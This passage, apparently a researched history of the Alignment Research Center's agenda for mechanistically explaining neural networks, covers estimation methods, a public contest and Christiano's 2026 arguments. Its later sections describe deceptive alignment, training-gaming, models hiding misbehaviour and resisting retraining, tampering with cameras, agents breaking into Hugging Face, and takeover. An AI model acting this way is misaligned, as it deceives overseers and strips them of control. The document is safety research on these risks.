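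Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows of no connection between them. An explanation that derives both from gravity looks better than one that lists them separately. A program rewarded for better explanations might therefore spend its budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the deception. To prevent this, the program should explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi found this idea as unclear here as in the estimation of rare outputs. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he saw no meaning in asking what such a network understands.

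ARC also considered starting from the slow catastrophe detector that is part of its plan for estimating rare outputs. The program would work backwards from the detector's output to the parts of the model that affect it, and ignore everything else. Matolcsi knew of no actual plan for doing this.

One commenter defended ARC by pointing out that ordinary training faces the same difficulty. Language models learn through gradient descent which facts to memorize and which to derive from a general rule, without anyone specifying this. A good loss for explanations might similarly produce explanations that treat as brute facts only what the model memorizes rather than derives. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent allocates capacity to whatever improves predictions, whereas an explanation has to devote capacity to scheming even if scheming doesn't affect performance, while ignoring countless other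 things that don't affect it either.

He had a more practical concern about timing. ARC wants to build the explanation while the model trains, beginning with the long phase when it learns to predict text. During that phase there is no diamond or catastrophe to explain, so the explanation has to cover prediction in general and be easy to adapt later. If a company only wants to fine-tune a model it trained years ago, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

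### Explaining a diamond by what an agent wants

A model's success often depends on things outside it. If it solves problems by running Python code, a full explanation has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the internet or talks to people, the explanation has to cover those too, and no analysis of the weights could do that. ARC again answered that an explanation needs to include only what the model knows. But such an explanation might show only why the model believes it will succeed, and ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

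People usually deal with this by referring to goals. For example, someone can expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because they know that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock the shelves, even without knowing where the food comes from or which lorry will bring it. Matolcsi called explanations like this teleological, and thought there was no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

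The same shortcut would fail in ARC's vault, however. Suppose the explanation is that the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is very good at getting what it wants. This predicts the footage equally well whether the AI keeps thieves out or lets the diamond be stolen and feeds the cameras a false picture. An anomaly detector that relied on this explanation would attribute the footage to the usual reason in both cases, so it would miss the theft.

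A ban on goals inside the AI wouldn't be enough, because the AI can hire people or build another AI to do the work. The explanation "They are competent and will do what they were hired for" again applies whether the job is guarding the diamond or tampering with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned where ARC would draw the line.

He put the chance that the full agenda would work at about 0%, whereas his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He still thought ARC's work might produce a useful interpretability technique along the way.

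### Hilton's concessions

Hilton thought Matolcsi had described the plan and its problems fairly. He basically agreed that explaining everything in a network was a daunting goal, but still considered it promising. He wanted ARC to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them, and hoped to begin with networks that perform purely algorithmic tasks, where every fact has an explanation in principle.

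Matolcsi answered that a method for realistic networks couldn't leave out empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded the point, since any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined set of inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. One neural network could generate the inputs and another could recognize the catastrophe, which would make the question purely mathematical. But the generator would also have learned from real data, so someone would have to explain the generator too.

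Hilton didn't think regularities were a bigger challenge than explanations. He still preferred to start with explanations, because he expected the problem of regularities to become clearer once ARC had a working notion of explanation. But he now thought both were worth some work.

### Christiano's answer in 2026

Christiano replied to Matolcsi after returning to ARC in 2026. He agreed that ARC had lacked a clear view of some of these questions in 2025, and described a plan he considered bolder and easier to prove wrong.

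In 2025 ARC had expected to accept even some facts of pure logic without explanation. One example was the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano had found this scary, because anyone who accepts the queen's value without explanation could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone. For instance, it should be possible to work out from a model's weights that losing the queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would rely on observation only for facts about data from an unknown source.

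This seems to make capacity allocation harder, since there is now much more to explain. Christiano's solution is to change the estimator. In place of a single heuristic estimator $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)$ of a quantity $X$ given an argument $\pi$, ARC now imagines a whole family,

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where $m$ is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If someone has chosen $X$ at random, as when it is the average output of a network with random weights, there is no special structure to point out. The advice $\pi$ can be empty, and a larger $m$ gives a better estimate. If $X$ has a lot of structure, $\pi$ has to supply it.

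*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an outside introduction to this work, describes the case that matters for alignment, in which a program learns the advice for a trained network while the network trains, using the same amount of computation. Christiano hopes that a network with a trillion parameters will need a single $\pi$ of about a trillion parameters, which would help answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question may need more advice. If it takes $n$ bits to pick out the question, the answer may be surprising just because someone chose that question from $2^n$ possible questions, so the estimator may need another $n$ bits.

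$\pi$ then describes the structure that training has put into the model, so nobody has to choose which behaviours it should explain. There are still endless unimportant details, but the estimator deals with those by calculating for longer. In the apple and Moon example, the program would not need to look for a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

This is a good answer to Matolcsi's objection about allocation, provided that such a $\pi$ exists and a program can learn it with those resources. ARC has given up the option of explaining only the dangerous parts, so the whole difficulty is now finding a complete explanation. Christiano similarly wrote that the changes make the agenda look more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps.

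ARC illustrates the difficulty with AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But that program takes as long to run as the original training did. Useful advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last.

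### What still has to come from data

Christiano proposes to learn facts about the world much as a model does, by training a flexible representation to make predictions. One such fact might be that a calculator gives correct results. ARC would then take these facts as given and derive the network's performance from them. It would thus be explaining the model's real success rather than the model's beliefs about that success, which answers Matolcsi's question about what would be explained.

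Christiano acknowledged that the plan again raises the problem of capacity allocation, because someone has to decide which facts about the world to learn. He suggested learning whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. ARC had given this problem less attention than the rest of the plan.

He also responded to the worry that "the model is nice when asked" might be accepted as a brute fact. He argued that the learner would prefer simple facts. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up only a tiny set of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible learner would not adopt it as a fact about the data when simpler facts and the model's own workings account for the same behaviour.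 Instead of the line that Matolcsi wanted drawn, this gives a preference that a computer could apply, though nobody has tested it on a real network.

The new plan only partly answers the objection about goals. It requires an account of how a planner inside the network works, because the planner is a computation. But an estimator could predict the footage very accurately from the planner's aim alone, which is to have the cameras show a diamond. The danger therefore remains if developers ask only about the footage. To avoid it, they would have to ask a question whose answer depends on the diamond itself, or find a way to tell one reason from another, which is the unsolved problem of anomaly detection.

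Agents outside the network are harder still. ARC justifies learning about the world from samples by arguing that training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature that way. This argument is reasonable for a calculator, or for how often users want help with their homework, but much less convincing for people the model has hired or an AI it has built. Christiano agreed with Matolcsi about AI that builds further AI, and narrowed what ARC promises. An aligned system might fail to align its successors, just as it might fail at any other task. ARC offers a way to align systems of the present kind but doesn't guarantee anything about what those systems go on to make.

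Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. Christiano proposed starting with networks that operate in a well-defined computational setting, such as a Python interpreter. If ARC can't explain those, it won't be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities in the data. In 2026 ARC still didn't have one non-trivial example in which it fully understood how to turn a network's structure into advice, and one of its researchers wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

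## 2025–2026: predicting a network's average output better than sampling does

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still couldn't explain a trained network, but in 2025 it adopted a test for any estimate of a network's average output. An estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. ARC explained in *Competing with sampling* that it had previously had no benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough.

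### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is $10^{-18}$. Random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ inputs to find one where all three hold. Estimating the conditions separately takes about a million inputs for each, or three million in all.

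ARC doesn't expect such a large advantage everywhere, so its conjecture is weaker. Averaging a network's output over $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always achieve an error at least this low in about the time that $N$ runs take. In its average-case form, the network's weights are random, the estimator receives no advice, and its error only has to be small on average over the choice of weights.

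The form with advice covers every possible setting of the weights $\theta$. For each network design, there should be one estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for each $\theta$ some advice $\pi$ of about the same length as $\theta$, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,N) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

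Here $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output, $x$ is the random input to average over, and $c$ is a randomly chosen context, such as a question about the network. The context keeps the advice $\pi$ from simply stating the answer, because the same $\pi$ has to help with many questions that nobody has chosen in advance.

Another version of the claim is that for any program that trains the weights, a second program can produce the advice alongside it in comparable time. If the second program takes as long as the first, total computing time doubles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but it exceeds the "slightly more" that ARC's original standard of competitiveness allowed.

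The argument for the principle is that anything sampling can detect should come from either a reason or a limited amount of chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, while a crude calculation predicts 50%. Sampling can detect the difference in about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice can then identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run the circuit on each of their settings.

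If it has time for only 512 of them, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. When part of the answer is pure chance, even perfect advice may give only a small advantage, so ARC promises only to match sampling. ARC hopes for a much larger advantage on trained networks, which should have a lot of structure for the advice to describe.

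### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't a fully formal conjecture. In a 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer, one of its researchers, gave the working rule that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every component of a network as well as to the whole.

Winer illustrates it with a question about whole numbers. Let $\lambda(i)$ be 1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three, so $\lambda(12) = -1$. The quantity to estimate is

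$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i)$$

Suppose someone checks $m = 1{,}000$ random numbers and finds that 520 have an even count (+1) and 480 an odd one (−1), so the values add up to 40. A sampling estimator divides by $m$ and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that even and odd counts are equally common and that different numbers are unrelated. Under that presumption, the 1,000 values are no evidence about the other billion or so, so the estimator divides by $2^{30}$ and returns about 0.00000004. The estimates differ by a factor of $2^{30}/m$, or roughly a million.

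If the values behave like independent coin tosses, $S$ will typically be about $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003, while the typical error of 1,000 samples is about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times more accurate, but it would be very inaccurate if the presumption were badly wrong. Choosing the numbers at random doesn't break Winer's rule, because the estimator uses chance only to decide what to examine.

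Mathematicians had long since proved that even and odd counts are equally common in the long run. Winer wrote that the independence of different values was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every $\delta > 0$,

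$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda(i)\Big| \le C_\delta\, N^{1/2+\delta}$$

for some constant $C_\delta$. Now that the hypothesis is proved, this bound holds too. The total grows hardly faster than it would for coin tosses, which is what the mechanistic estimate needs when $N$ is large.

This doesn't establish that different values are independent, so Winer's remark claimed too much. For example, it doesn't show that $\lambda(i)$ and $\lambda(i+1)$ are uncorrelated, which is part of a separate conjecture by the mathematician Sarvadaman Chowla. The bound also doesn't determine the size of $S$ at $2^{30}$, although a computer can calculate that. ARC's broader claim is that whenever such a presumption fails, someone could give the estimator an argument that corrects it. A proof that one presumption gives the right answer isn't much evidence for this broader claim.

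### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's main success so far is with an average-case problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the outputs in the previous layer. The networks have $L$ hidden layers, with $n$ neurons in each layer. Their weights are random, and their inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over all inputs from its weights.

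The algorithm uses cumulants, which measure how groups of values vary together, and never runs an input through the network. ARC had applied cumulants to arithmetic circuits in 2022.

1. It starts with the inputs, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and are unrelated to one another.
2. It works out what the layer's weights do to the cumulants. This step adds no error, because there is an exact rule for weighted sums.
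3. It estimates what the activation function, such as ReLU, does to them.
4. It repeats the last two steps for each layer, then returns the means at the end.

The third step is where the approximation comes in. If the value entering a neuron is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after ReLU is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of falling below a given value. In the first layer every mean is 0 and the values really are normal, so the formula gives exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. In later layers the values are only close to normal, and the higher cumulants measure how far they depart from it. To update those, the algorithm replaces ReLU with the polynomials that fit it best under the normal approximation.

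A straightforward version of this fails. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the terms involving different neurons that the polynomial approximation drops become negligible in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the error from dropping terms that repeat a neuron doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate correction for those terms. When they removed this correction and a related one, the estimates no longer got more accurate as width increased.

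With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$. If $K = 3$, doubling the width $n$ cuts the squared error by a factor of about eight. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a large enough width, their best version reaches a given small error in $1/n$ of the time sampling takes, up to constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others such as ReLU.

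The tests used ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, with 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the method became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on operation counts rather than running time, and other parts of the program took up most of the running time.

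The results for rare events matter most for ARC's plans. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only when a value exceeds 3, and gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. Once an event is rarer than about one in 5,700, estimates from that many samples are less accurate on average than guessing zero. The new method's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. This is much better than the earlier results on language models, where ARC's preferred methods were less accurate than importance sampling, but the networks in this test were untrained.

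The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit, or as the required error shrinks while the width stays fixed. They also used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees only apply to random weights.

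### Averages of random products

ARC had already solved some simpler problems of the same kind. One was to estimate the chance that a random direction in $n$-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of all of $k$ other random directions. Each condition holds half the time, so the default estimate is $2^{-k}$. The chance changes if some of the $k$ directions point slightly towards or away from each other. For two directions with a dot product of 0.1, for example, it is 26.6% instead of 25%.

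ARC's algorithm estimates the average of a product of $k$ functions, each of which outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the functions together one at a time, replacing the result after each multiplication with the closest polynomial of low degree, and then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The maximum degree is the largest $d$ for which $n^d \le N$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $N$ is the number of samples to compete with. For 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the maximum degree is 2.

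By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center had extended this work to random logical formulas and to the permanents of matrices filled with random 1s and −1s. It had no general solution for directions spread unevenly across the space, and it didn't know whether the estimator would need advice for learned directions.

### A public contest

In late May 2026, ARC opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible ones to be mechanistic. Entrants wrote a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron. AIcrowd scored each program by its squared error on the final layer, multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by 0.5 if it used less than half.

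After a warm-up round, the contest had two phases. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the terms:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Arithmetic operations per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Total prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |
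| Highest prize for score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Prize for best algorithmic idea | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Either budget is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. A participant who surveyed entrants' published methods reached the same conclusion (jamesrahenry, 2026, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*).

Many of the leading published entries used carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Several teams used a set of 66,048 directions known to be spread very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of this kind that doesn't depend on the network, and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Another entrant proved that,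 for an idealized network, no fixed set of that size with positive weights could improve on it by more than about 0.023%.

Entrants also used the network's internals, mostly to save computation. For instance, they found neurons that almost never fire and left them out, which let them take more samples. One of the best published entries used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct its samples, which lowered its final error by 17.6%.

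The same team's fully mechanistic entry had nearly eight times the squared error of the evenly spread directions. Counting only arithmetic, it used about 0.5 billion operations, enough for only about 120 ordinary runs, which would have given an error more than a hundred times larger. But it could not make good use of the rest of the budget. Tracking all cumulants up to fourth order took around 100 billion operations and gave about twice the entry's error. The MSP requires an estimator that matches sampling at every budget, and none of the published formulas did so for large budgets at this depth.

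Better programming would help only up to a point. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that one team found a formula would have placed only about fifth even with the exact means and covariances at every layer. The top of the public leaderboard is harder to interpret, because many high-scoring entrants didn't publish their methods. A final rescore also removed two entries whose scores no published technique could explain.

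Using evenly spread directions is also hard to classify in ARC's terms. ARC has suggested, as a rough guide, that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling, and this one does, because its list of directions is fixed. Under Winer's rule, the method still isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the network behaves in untested directions much as it does in the tested ones.

ARC and AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods based on cumulants a better chance. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the estimates from covariance propagation and sampling, weighting them 75% and 25%. If the two errors are uncorrelated and these weights are the best ones, the combination's squared error should be 25% lower than that of covariance propagation alone. The entry reported an error 24.85% lower than its baseline.

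Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd's announcements name no winners for either phase, so the main evidence on whether reading the weights can beat improved sampling is still Phase 1, in which it did not. The prize for the best algorithmic idea has a different standard. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it will go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding, and that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

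### Tiny trained networks

ARC studies random networks as a first step, and has had much less success with trained ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that have learned simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, meaning they process one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. For ARC, explaining such a network means working out its accuracy mechanistically.

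| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full explanation, far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained, roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, no competitive estimate |

Given two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, the 10-parameter network bases its answer on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$. The positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ across a few wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In most regions, the answer is right if the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is wrong only in a thin sliver beside the line $x_0 = x_1$. This sliver contains about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate.

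ARC also applied surprise accounting, its measure of how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. The checks on the weights contributed 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the easier regions contributed 4, and the near-equality in the other two contributed 22. The total, 40 bits, is plausibly no more than training needed to find the network, so ARC considers the explanation complete. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

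In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far with one position left out, which helps find the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, while leaving out the 9 gives 5, the second-largest number. ARC hand-built a network that uses 22 neurons to calculate all ten of these maxima and is 99% accurate.

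That is better than the trained network, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions, so it couldn't use those descriptions to estimate the accuracy adequately.

Sampling is a strong baseline even here. One run of the network takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million and measure the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this kind of performance mechanistically, and would consider success on most of its larger models a major breakthrough. The inputs are random numbers and the task has an exact definition, so the difficulty can't come from facts about the world that are missing from the weights.

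### From random weights to learned structure

The guarantees for random networks hold only on average over the choice of weights. An estimator can be badly wrong about one network in a million without much effect on that average, but training might select that network. If someone draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output, whatever part of that output an estimator treats as chance will be unusually high. A program that tracked the selection could report this in its advice, but the estimator would have to accept that advice without checking it.

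The first trained network ARC seriously attempted was very wide, with a single hidden layer, and training adjusted only its second layer of weights. ARC didn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, because it drops the high-order cumulants, and training can choose weights that make those the largest. Instead, the advice lists the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believed a program could learn these coefficients during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series based on them. In late 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous, and was still looking for a faster method for smaller layers.

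For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random remainder. The advice would describe the structured part, and a method designed for random weights would handle the remainder. Winer calls this an attempt to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones. Weights that look extremely unusual for a random network might be typical of some other distribution, which the advice would specify.

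One way to describe a network's structure is to compress the network. Thomas Read illustrates how this could work with a network that does the same complicated calculation in two layers. A layer-by-layer estimator doesn't account for the fact that the two results always match. But a program that stores the calculation once and copies it is shorter than the full list of weights, and an estimator that works from this program can account for the match.

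ARC proposes first finding an estimator that works without advice on anything that can't be efficiently compressed, meaning that no much shorter program can rebuild it quickly. For a trained network, the advice would be a compressed version of the network, and the estimator would work on that instead. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also make the network compressible. If so, a fully compressed network would have no such structure left, and a method that works for random cases should work for it too.

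The results on wide random networks don't provide that estimator, because the compressed version of a network is a program, not another wide network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would need an average-case method for a kind of model that can carry out any computation, such as recurrent networks. ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. It was also unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression in the time training takes.

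## 2026: Christiano's return and the revised case for the agenda

When Christiano returned to ARC, it couldn't yet explain a network with 432 parameters, but he argued that its plan to explain networks with trillions was still worth pursuing. He probably returned between June and late July 2026. In early June, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still described him in its online profile *Paul Christiano* as having previously run ARC. By 22 July he was calling himself its executive director on his own website. Hilton, the previous executive director, stayed on as vice-president of research. In September ARC still had only five full-time researchers, including Christiano, although he had expected it to grow quickly.

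He also spends one day a week advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In September he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The Foundation says he will take no part in the Center's work on OpenAI or on model evaluations.

### Reward-seekers and schemers

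Christiano published *Returning to ARC* around the start of August. His argument begins with how developers now train AI agents, by rewarding success at a task and penalizing whatever bad behaviour they can detect. A model might respond by behaving well, or it might keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks the evidence of recent years has made the second outcome look more likely.

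Escaping human control could let a powerful model of this kind cheat without a penalty. Developers who noticed would try to regain control and retrain the model, so it would have a reason to stop them from noticing or from regaining control. A very capable and widely used model might succeed permanently.

Christiano isn't sure that more training would make models robust reward-seekers, but he thinks some of the alternatives are worse. In his view, current systems care about the task in front of them and would take over only if that helped with the task. A model with ambitious long-term goals might look better behaved, because it would want developers to deploy it as widely as possible and would do whatever looked good in every evaluation. If gradient descent nudged a model towards such goals, the model would score higher, and further training might make it smarter without correcting its goals.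 He adds that the training data contains plenty of agents with long-term ambitions, which makes such goals easier to acquire.

This is deceptive alignment. Christiano now treats it as fact that models know when developers are evaluating them, which comes close to meeting one of the three conditions Hubinger and colleagues give for deceptive alignment. It is still a guess that training will give a model long-term goals.

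### Methods that could fail together

Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups. Some researchers study how models generalize, so that developers can adjust training to make good behaviour more likely. Others monitor and restrict models so that a takeover attempt would fail, or change training so that it doesn't encourage one. The rest try to detect misalignment, through evaluations or by examining a model's internals.

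Capable models may end up training-gaming, which means doing whatever training is most likely to reinforce, no matter how developers set up the details. In that case every method based on adjusting the training fails at once. Monitoring relies on people being able to recognize a harmful action, at least when an AI assistant points it out. Once models are capable enough, people will no longer be able to tell a real warning from a false one, which would undermine many forms of monitoring at about the same time. Detection can reveal a problem, but developers then have to go back to the other methods or slow down. Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

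Some invented numbers show how much a common cause matters. Let $q$ be the probability that a single cause defeats every method, and suppose that otherwise each of $k$ methods fails independently with probability $f$. The chance that they all fail is

$$q + (1-q)f^k$$

If $f$ is 70% and there are ten methods, this is about 3% when $q$ is zero and about 27% when $q$ is 25%. Ten more methods of the same kind would lower the second figure only to about 25%, but a method that doesn't share the weakness could lower it much further.

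### Preparing a backup

If existing methods break down, Christiano expects safety work to give people months or years, not decades, to find something else. He doesn't expect people to use that time well. They would be busy with immediate threats. AI would speed up a great deal of work but might still produce strategy and conceptual research that only looks good in the short term, and people might be unable to check unfamiliar solutions fast enough to rely on them. He therefore wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

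Christiano wouldn't bet on researchers knowing more once they see how the methods fail. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he thinks there is no conceptually new step between a model that does this for reward and one that would try to take over the US government. He also thinks the systems are predictable enough to prepare for. In 2016 he guessed that transformative AI might be a large neural network with memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026, and expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

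That record is weaker support than it seems, because foreseeing the kind of AI that would be built didn't lead Christiano to the right alignment method for it. By his own account, iterated amplification, the method he was developing at the time, turned out to need further fundamental ideas.

AI assistance also complicates the case for starting early. ARC was hiring someone to automate its research, because language models could increasingly do its technical work. Later models might repeat years of ARC's present work in weeks. Christiano would presumably reply that overloaded people will struggle to take on ambitious projects unless someone has already systematized them. On that view, ARC's main contribution might be a well-defined problem for later AI to work on, even if ARC doesn't solve it.

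### Two bets and their odds

ARC plans to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build a better loss function from the predictions. Schematically, ARC would minimize

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{G}\big(H_{D'}(\theta) \mid \pi\big)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, and $H_{D'}(\theta)$ is how often the model would do harm on another distribution of inputs, $D'$, including situations that developers can't stage. $\mathbb{G}$ estimates this frequency from an explanation $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that estimate.

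The plan depends on two bets. The first is a broad form of the no-coincidence principle, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. Christiano says that in essentially every such case people have eventually understood the result well enough to calculate it approximately. By contrast, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can work out the figure from its weights. Christiano attributes this to the network's size. He thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed. Matolcsi's worry about the Hadamard conjecture, for which he and his colleagues found no simple argument, is a reason to be a little less sure.

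The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it finds. Christiano puts this at less than 50-50. The analogy has a selection problem, because mathematicians tend to pursue questions they have some hope of answering, while gradient descent keeps anything that lowers the loss.

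| Christiano's estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 20–30% | Existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman |
| Less than 50% | Finding explanations of networks is tractable |
| About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before such AI makes human labour obsolete |
| From 20% to 19.6%, for example | The fall in overall risk from ARC's work over the next few years |
| "Significant", within 6–12 months | The chance of finding out that the plan has failed, if it does fail |

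The most ambitious goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. The fall in risk is 2% of the total, though it looks tiny. ARC's current work would achieve that if, for instance, it made success four percentage points more likely and success would halve the risk.

Christiano's later statements suggest there is less time for any of this. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of a takeover within a year was more like 10% than 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow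 down. If it arrived that soon, ARC might only just have learned whether its first step works. ARC's research would help mainly if superintelligence takes longer to arrive or developers slow down.

Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which strengthens the case for a backup. This is consistent with the 20–30% figure, which covers all existing methods together and a less extreme level of ability.

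### What has changed since 2021

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why current methods may not last | They could fail soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning | Models may game their training whatever developers adjust |
| Why do theory now | Theorists can study problems that weak models don't show yet | Models show the problems, but this may not suggest a cure |
| What ARC is looking for | A training strategy | Explanations of networks, then a strategy based on them |
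| How ARC rejects an idea | Someone describes a plausible failure | It predicts less accurately than sampling, or scales worse than training |
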